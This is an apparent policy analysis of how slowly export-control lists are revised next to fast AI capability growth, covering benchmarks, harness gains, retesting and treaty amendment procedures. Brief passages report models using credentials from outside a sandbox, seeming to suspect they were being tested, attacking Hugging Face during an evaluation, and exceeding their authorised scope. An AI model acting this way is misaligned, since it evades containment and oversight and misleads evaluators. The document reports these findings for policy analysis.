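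Companies can plan around fixed update dates. A developer could release a model the day after an update and have nearly six months before the next one. Officials would then be tempted to call ordinary gaps emergencies, particularly if the regular procedure was slow or deadlocked. A narrow emergency power is likely to stay narrow only if the scheduled revisions happen.

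## Frontier model releases during one revision cycle

When the Wassenaar plenary in Vienna closed on 4 December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable AI model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It had lost that lead after one week. The control list changes that members agreed at the plenary became EU law on 20 November 2026, 351 days after it closed.

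None of those changes concerned AI models, so no developer benefited from this delay. But the dates show how much the models would have changed between the agreement of an AI entry in Vienna and its publication in the Official Journal.

### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the index from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

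| Leading model | Developer | Release | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | At least 84 |

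OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167. At least six models therefore set a record during the 351 days. The top score rose by about 14 points, or 70% of the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A slowly revised control list would have kept up better a few years ago. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, so a revision that began on its release date and took as long as the EU's would have finished a day before another model took the lead. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4 up to June 2026, none of which had led for 100 days, and puts the median lead at about seven weeks. The EU's 2026 update took more than seven weeks just to get from adoption to publication.

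The number of records is less certain than the rise in the score. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. In an earlier edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. A stricter test would count a new leader only when its whole interval lies above the old leader's. Between December and June that happened once, in March, when GPT-5.4 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro. This test is probably too strict, since Epoch AI expects that ignoring insignificant changes would lengthen several leads only "moderately". Even by this test, the lead changed eight months before the EU list took effect.

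Developers released several more models just before the new list became law. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI said the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found Google's Gemini 4 Neon only slightly better than the previous version but about 17% cheaper per task. Lower prices also matter for control because they let more people use the same capability.

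### Growth during a lag

Counting releases treats a large advance and a small one alike. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth while a revision is under way is

*G* = 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

where *L* is the revision lag and *D* is the doubling time, both in days. A lag of two doubling times means fourfold growth, and a lag of three means eightfold.

The best-known doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, then fit a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a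 time horizon of about 110 minutes.

The doubling time depends on the years included. METR (2026) puts it at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have both estimated about four months. Epoch AI dates a speed-up of about 40% to October 2024, so the 196-day figure probably gives too much weight to the slower, earlier years.

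The table applies all three to the EU's 351 days and to the 600 days between the Novichok proposal and its entry into force. The last column starts from the 320 minutes that METR reported in January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released ten days before the plenary closed.

| Doubling time | Growth in 351 days | Growth in 600 days | Horizon after 351 days, from 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
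| 196 days | 3.5 times | 8 times | 18 hours |
| About 4 months (122 days) | 7 times | 30 times | 39 hours |
| 89 days | 15 times | 107 times | 82 hours |

A longer lag also makes growth harder to predict. After 351 days the fastest trend gives about four times as much growth as the slowest, and after 600 days almost thirteen times as much. Officials who draft a threshold have to guess what models will be able to do when it takes effect, so a slower procedure leaves them less sure what the entry will cover.

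Rearranging the formula gives *L* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>*G*, the longest lag that keeps growth within a chosen limit. If officials could tolerate one doubling between the decision and its legal effect, they would have between 89 and 196 days. Under the EU's actual timetable, growth would stay within one doubling only if the doubling time were at least 351 days.

Epoch AI's index makes progress look less dramatic because it rises in a straight line. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model. At the newer rate, the index gains 13.5 points in 351 days and 23 points in 600 days, the latter slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index and the time horizon use different scales, so a straight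 line on one can accompany exponential growth on the other.

### The limit of METR's measurements

Two of the projected horizons in the table are far beyond what METR can reliably measure, and the third is near the limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". In January 2026, METR had tried to extend the range by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Thirty-one long tasks are still too few to measure the strongest models well, since those models now complete many of them.

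The formula extends an earlier trend into a range with little reliable data, and growth may have sped up or slowed down. Nobody therefore knows how much the time horizon grew between the Wassenaar plenary and the EU's new list.

The earlier data also have errors. The human completion times are uncertain, and METR (2026) suspects that this inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the error affected only the model at the end of the 351 days, a 30% reduction would turn sevenfold growth into fivefold growth, and a 60% reduction would turn it into threefold growth. If the error inflated the horizons at both ends by the same percentage, the growth factor would not change.

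### Cyber capability and open weights

Cybersecurity is the best documented of the skills that a list entry might name. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two upper levels for cyber capability. Roughly, a model is "High" if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

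OpenAI first treated a model as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model 208 days later, on 1 September. If the December 2025 plenary had agreed to control models at the High level before any existed, the entry would have started to bind EU exporters 80 days after OpenAI named its first Critical model.

These levels are closer to what officials care about than a general score, but OpenAI defines them and judges its own models against them. OpenAI also labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so the model may have been somewhat below that level. The actual climb from High to Critical would then have taken even less than 208 days.

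Other companies reported large gains over shorter periods. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans for vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own test of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The two results suggest different rates of progress, partly because a test score has less room to rise as it approaches 100%.

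Open-weight models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. With a four-month lag, a closed model released on the day the plenary ended would have had an open-weight equal by early April, more than seven months before the EU list changed.

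Open-weight models took longer to catch up with some leading models. On Epoch AI's September scores, the first to pass Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, eight months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Kimi K3 also passed GPT-5.3 Codex, only five months after that model's release. By 1 September, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's March score. Small differences in score can shift these dates, since GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, had come within about a point of Gemini 3 Pro in June. But even eight months is less than the EU's 351 days.

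Chinese models are also relevant under Wassenaar's criterion of foreign availability. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. At that average lag, a capability that only American companies had when the plenary agreed to control it would have a Chinese equivalent before the EU entry took effect.

If the delay of four to seven months also holds for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. That is at least six months before an entry adopted at the December 2026 plenary could bind EU exporters. A rule that took effect within days, as the US remote-access rule did, could restrict the weights for several months before an open equivalent appeared, but only if officials started work on the rule as soon as the capability emerged.

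### Scores and dangers

A sceptic can accept these dates and still deny that the lists are late, because control lists exist to prevent harm, and a model that does better on tests may not make anyone more dangerous.

METR (2026) supports part of this objection, warning that time horizons differ between kinds of task by orders of magnitude. A follow-up to its original study found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only about two minutes. If two skills both double every four months, the one that is 40 to 100 times behind needs 21 to 27 months to reach the other's current level, so a control list that comes too late for coding could still be early for another skill.

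The most direct test in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other only the internet. If AI models' high test scores meant practical danger, the group with AI should have done much better.

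In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

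The trial is good evidence against the claim that any novice with a chatbot could make a virus in mid-2025. It is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the work. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model or need it less.

The trial's age is the bigger problem for deciding whether to revise a list today. The best model on Epoch AI's index scored about 147 when the trial began. The top score was 156 by the month Hong and colleagues published the trial, and 167 by September. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Officials who insist on this standard of evidence before they propose an entry would add at least half a year to the revision lag, but if they act without it, they may restrict useful research tools to prevent a danger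 that does not exist.

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson counts about 1,500 high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release.

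The increase in disclosures is an effect on the world rather than a score, but it doesn't measure attacks. Organisations disclose flaws largely so that people can fix them, so more disclosures may make software safer. The timing also doesn't prove that AI found most of the flaws. Still, the increase came within three months of the announcement, and an attacker with the same model could find the same flaws. Vulnerability research needs only a computer, whereas the participants in the biology trial had to learn to handle cells and liquids, which probably explains much of the difference between the two cases.

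A newer model can also be safer in some respects. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a restriction based on this behaviour could have become obsolete before it took legal effect. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested.

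These results weaken the case for a single deadline across all AI capabilities. A year's delay may have mattered little in biology up to mid-2025, but in cybersecurity the whole rise from High to Critical would have happened during that year.

### When developers slow down

Developers partly control the doubling time, which the formula treats as given. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused further training and testing of its most capable models after another incident. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

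If every developer had stopped improving its models for two weeks, growth over the 351 days would have fallen only slightly, from 7.3 times to 6.8 times, assuming a four-month doubling time. A lasting slowdown that raised the doubling time to eight months would have cut growth to 2.7 times, as would halving the revision lag.

The pauses also affected public releases. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the gap in public releases was modest. OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and officials drafting a control list could not have planned around either date.

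## Capability gains after a model is released

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On its own, the model solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, according to ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test. On 20 November the AI company Poetiq announced results from a system that ran Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's own software. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that ARC Prize later verified a score of 54% for this system.

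Gemini 3 Pro itself did not change in those two days, so a count of model releases would miss the gain. A control list entry that was accurate on the day the model came out can become outdated in the same way.

### Four sources of change

Elicitation, or getting more out of an existing model, covers several changes that a law may need to treat differently. Someone can improve the harness, the software that runs the model on a task and manages its tools and memory. They can also pay for more computing power when running the model, so that it works longer or makes more attempts. They can train it further, which changes its weights. A developer can also replace the model with a new checkpoint, a later saved version of the weights, under the same name.

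| Change | New weights? | Who can make it | Adds to training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness | No | Anyone with access to the model | No |
| More computing at use | No | Anyone who can pay | No |
| Further training | Yes | The developer, anyone with open weights, and some customers | Yes |
| New checkpoint, same name | Yes | The developer | Yes, if it had more training |

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can limit what customers spend and which tools they connect, but nobody can impose these limits once the weights are public.

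### Compute-equivalent gain

Techniques that improve scores on unrelated tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

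1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1%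 of the compute of the original training.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some techniques made the model a hundred times more expensive to run. The gains also varied widely between tasks. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

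Those figures describe models that are now several generations old. In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the same unit to reasoning models. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for one family of models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. The central estimate was that reasoning training improved scores as much as multiplying training compute by about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute. Part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer when answering. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

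OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how much a little further training can improve a model's capabilities without adding much to its total compute. OpenAI sold o1 under a new name, so it is not an example of a product improving after its release.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a technique then gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task. On that task the model performs like one trained with

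5 × 10<sup>25</sup> × 5 = 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

If the technique needed fine-tuning that used 1% as much compute as the original training, the total counted under the law would be 5.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model would stay at about half of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold while performing like one well above it. Officials would have to lower the threshold to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to cover every model that could match an unimproved 10<sup>26</sup> model with the technique. For a gain of 20, they would have to lower it to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, half the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

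The factor applies only to the task measured. A gain of 5 in mathematics does not make a model five times larger in any general sense, and a technique for writing code may add nothing to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Work from 2026 mostly reports scores under different test conditions, without converting them into training compute. One of the largest score differences is on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

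ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

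*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both scores on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. The 37-point gap between them therefore reflects a difference in method rather than an improvement in Astra itself.

It is easy to mistake gains from a harness for gains from a model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

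OpenAI had already found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol after releasing it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 29 July 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on retained reasoning and automatic summaries, and that the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product already used both settings, so many customers had the stronger version.

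### Outside systems on ARC-AGI-2

Poetiq's result is better evidence of a gain after release, because Poetiq is an outside company that did not train the model it used. Such systems generate possible solutions, check them and revise them in a loop. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31, so the extra 23 points came from more computing as well as better software.

The Decoder reports that Poetiq later reached 75% with GPT-5.2, without special training or adjustments for the new model. The figure is the company's own and does not come from ARC Prize's official test set. If it is right, a harness can be ready before the model it improves is released, and some gains could appear the same day.

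*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported a system that scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on its own. The result was reported on 3 February 2026, 54 days after GPT-5.2 Pro's release. The system produces candidate answers through text, images and code, and a judge model then compares all the reasoning together. Land is an independent researcher, so work of this kind doesn't need a large laboratory.

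Land's paper also reports a score of 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro alone, but ARC Prize reports 31%. The higher figure matches the score of Poetiq's system, so Land may have attributed the harness's gain to the model. An official who copied that figure into a proposal would also overstate the model's score without the harness.

### Larger token budgets

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and testers usually limit how many it can use. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

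AISI's later *More compute, more capability* expressed this effect as time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. It reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Sevenfold growth is about 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated in February that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget produced a gain equal to about 13 months of progress at that rate. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI tested, which takes a person 12 hours.

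Larger inference budgets produce smaller gains outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in other subjects. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual published level to the study's limit.

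| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
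| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests had small gains partly because testers already give models large budgets for them. HealthBench scores, however, barely rose even when the budget increased more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. This is a problem for cyber controls, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked.

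The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that would work on any task, so specialised harnesses might have produced larger gains. Newer models tended to benefit more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than most of their successors.

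Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that strict test limits can hide a model's capabilities and that uncovering them can be expensive. The test has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer program checks every proof. A pre-release version of Astra had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and solved two.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The successful attempts at the three additional problems cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so the original $300 limit would have stopped all of them. But the whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and 172 attempts at the other problems solved none of them.

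By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That number includes solutions by anyone, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, so it isn't evidence of further improvement in Astra.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested two versions of it on simulated attacks against computer networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

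With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower points in the same direction, but that result is based on only three successes.

It is also unclear whether the model improved after release. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, and says Anthropic gave the April version to its outside partners. If AISI's first checkpoint was the internal one, the gap is between an unfinished model and the finished one. That gap would still matter to a regulator, because a classification based on the first checkpoint would have applied to a weaker model than the one people were using under the same name. A rule can avoid this problem by identifying the exact weights that officials tested and requiring the developer to report any replacement.

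### How soon the gains appear

The outside gains with known dates came two days after release for Poetiq's system and 54 days after for Land's. The EU took 351 days to copy an agreed change into its control list. This evidence suggests that an official who waited a few months to see what users could do with a new model would catch some important gains and still have most of a revision cycle left.

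This evidence is thin. Both cases come from one public competition, where people have a reason to announce good results immediately. People rarely report failed attempts, and a criminal group that builds a better harness won't publish it. No study seems to have followed one model for a year after release and repeatedly measured it with the best methods then available.

Many of the gains were also available at release. Anyone willing to pay for 50 million tokens could have used them on the first day, and OpenAI had built Astra's memory features before launch. A better first test would have measured these gains, so a second test is needed only for techniques that people invent later.

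Some techniques that improve a model after its release come from newer models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a strong model wrote a harness for a weaker one. The strong model analysed the task's structure once and built the results into software, and the weaker model then performed closer to the level of much stronger models. An old open-weight model could therefore become more capable each time a better model appears, even if its developer has abandoned it.

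### Reasons to expect smaller gains

The same study found the gains shrank as the weaker model got better, because it made fewer errors for the harness to correct. Astra's results fit this. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, so an outside system could add almost nothing to its score on that test. In 2025, ARC Prize expected general harness improvements to move into the developers' own products, and that seems to be happening.

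This conflicts with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra computing power, but task difficulty can explain the difference. A strong model has little room to improve on tasks it already does well, but more computing power lets it attempt longer tasks that older models could not finish. Controls mostly concern these longer tasks.

Developers may also be unable to train a model to match every gain that a harness provides. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to work without a harness performed worse than models of the same size that had one. Larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap. A developer can still include the harness in an online service, but anyone who tests only the model without the harness may underestimate the capabilities users will get.

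The computing needed at use also limits capability gains after release. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns from extra computing at use in every period studied. On one science test, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger model reached with about 111,000. That is 14 times as many, though the article gives the ratio as about 25. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute thresholds remain usable. The analysis supports this conclusion for models far below the threshold, though the work came out of a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty based on such thresholds.

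This trade-off is less reassuring for models just below the control threshold. If matching a model trained with ten times as much computing takes 25 times the computing at use, then matching one trained with twice as much takes only about 2.6 times. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> on suitable tasks, with a modest increase in computing at use.

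The price of reaching a given score on a general index also falls, by a median factor of 73 a year in Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, although other methods give very different rates. Much of the drop comes from switching to newer and smaller models, so the price of running an old model falls more slowly.

### What a list entry should measure

A developer can check a model once against an entry based on training compute, but the entry can't account for a better harness or a larger budget. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning protective measures that start below the level known to be dangerous. For example, a fivefold buffer would lower a compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The buffer would work from the first day without revision, but it would also cover many models that never become dangerous.

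A control-list entry based on a capability test has to specify the test conditions, including the token budget. Suppose a law covered models with an 80% cyber horizon of at least eight hours. By AISI's estimates, the leading models would be exempt if tested with 2.5 million tokens and covered if tested with 50 million, so a developer that could choose the budget could avoid the law by testing with the smaller one.

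Officials need a fixed test to compare models over time and a less restrictive one to decide what to control. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for its long-running trend but also tests models with much larger budgets. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses.

### Testing models again

Periodic retesting would let officials reclassify a model without rewriting the control-list entry. If an entry covers any model that reaches a stated level on the current official test, a model that reaches that level when retested would be covered. No other government would have to consent, so this could avoid the slowest part of a Wassenaar revision.

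The computing is affordable. Running AISI's suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks five times each, at the March average of $10 per run, would cost about $3,550 per model. Newer models may cost more to test, and very hard tasks do cost more, as the Erdős attempts showed. Staff who can build good harnesses are probably the larger expense, although officials could start with the systems that outsiders publish.

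Tests at launch, after one month, after three months and then twice a year would catch early gains sooner than tests at equal intervals, which matters because the dated gains came within two months. Officials should also retest when a developer replaces a checkpoint, adds powerful tools or sharply cuts its prices. AISI is trying to work out when a budget is large enough, by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Success at either would make frequent retesting easier.

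Retesting works best for models that developers run themselves. If a hosted model crosses a capability threshold in its third month, the developer can restrict access, limit spending or add safeguards. When an open-weight model crosses the threshold, defenders can use the test result to prepare, but copies of the model remain in use. The decision before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, and a safety margin below the threshold is more useful than a later test.

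Firms would lose some certainty if controls took account of capability gains after release. A developer could comply fully at launch and find its model controlled three months later because someone outside the company wrote better software for it. As with thresholds, fixed dates and advance notice would help, and so would published test conditions. But officials can't publish every test task, because developers could then train their models on the answers.

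## Treaty bodies that can amend rules without a new ratification

Retesting a model can change how a rule applies to it, but if the rule measures the wrong thing, someone has to rewrite it. When the rule is part of a treaty, governments usually negotiate an amendment and then each ratify it. A few treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, let members change technical provisions without ratification. Three systems do this much more often: the ship-safety rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the technical annexes of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

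The International Maritime Organization (IMO) stopped requiring ratification for technical changes because amendments weren't taking effect. Under the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment in writing. Members adopted six amendments between 1966 and 1973, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. Many governments probably had no objection but never sent their written acceptance. When states replaced the treaty in 1974, they switched to tacit acceptance, under which an amendment to the technical rules takes effect unless enough states object.

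Changes to the IMO's own founding treaty still need written acceptances. Members adopted an amendment in November 1991 to give a committee permanent status, and it took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Another amendment, from November 1993, took nine years to come into force.

### Three ways to change a rule

| | SOLAS (IMO) | Technical annexes (ICAO) | Adjustments (Montreal Protocol) |
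|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | All parties | A Council of 36 states | All parties |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of the Council | Two-thirds of those voting, including most developing countries and most others |
| Who can stop it after adoption | More than a third of parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | A majority of ICAO's 193 members | Nobody |
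| Opt-out for one state | Formal objection | Notice of a "difference" | None |
| Shortest time from adoption to effect | 18 months | About 3 months | About 6 months |

Article VIII of SOLAS, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the amendment procedure. A government submits a proposal, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. After adoption, states have at least a year to object, and the amendment enters into force six months after that. An amendment therefore takes at least 24 months from submission to legal effect. MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, has a minimum of 16 months from adoption, compared with 18 for SOLAS.

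The annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention contain ICAO's detailed standards for aircraft, crews and airports. A state that can't or won't follow a new standard tells ICAO how its own rules differ.

Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can adjust how fast they phase out a chemical that the treaty already controls. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. In practice the parties have agreed every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably helped them reach it, as it did with the Novichok entries.

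### From first proposal to legal effect

The legal minimums don't include the time spent drafting or any extra time that members choose to allow. One amendment from each system shows how much time these add.

| Amendment | Work begins | Adoption | Legal effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS rules on mooring ships | June 2015 | November 2020 | 1 January 2024 | About 8½ years |
| ICAO standard on tracking aircraft | May 2014 | November 2015 | 8 November 2018 | About 4½ years |
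| Montreal adjustment on HCFCs | March 2007 | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | About 14 months |

The IMO agreed in June 2015 to work on new rules for designing and maintaining mooring equipment, whose lines can snap under load and kill people on deck. Specialists negotiated the rules for several years. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the amendments at its November 2020 session, with an effective date of 1 January 2024, according to DNV GL's *Technical Regulatory News No. 23/2020* (2020). They took effect almost 38 months after adoption, more than twice the legal minimum.

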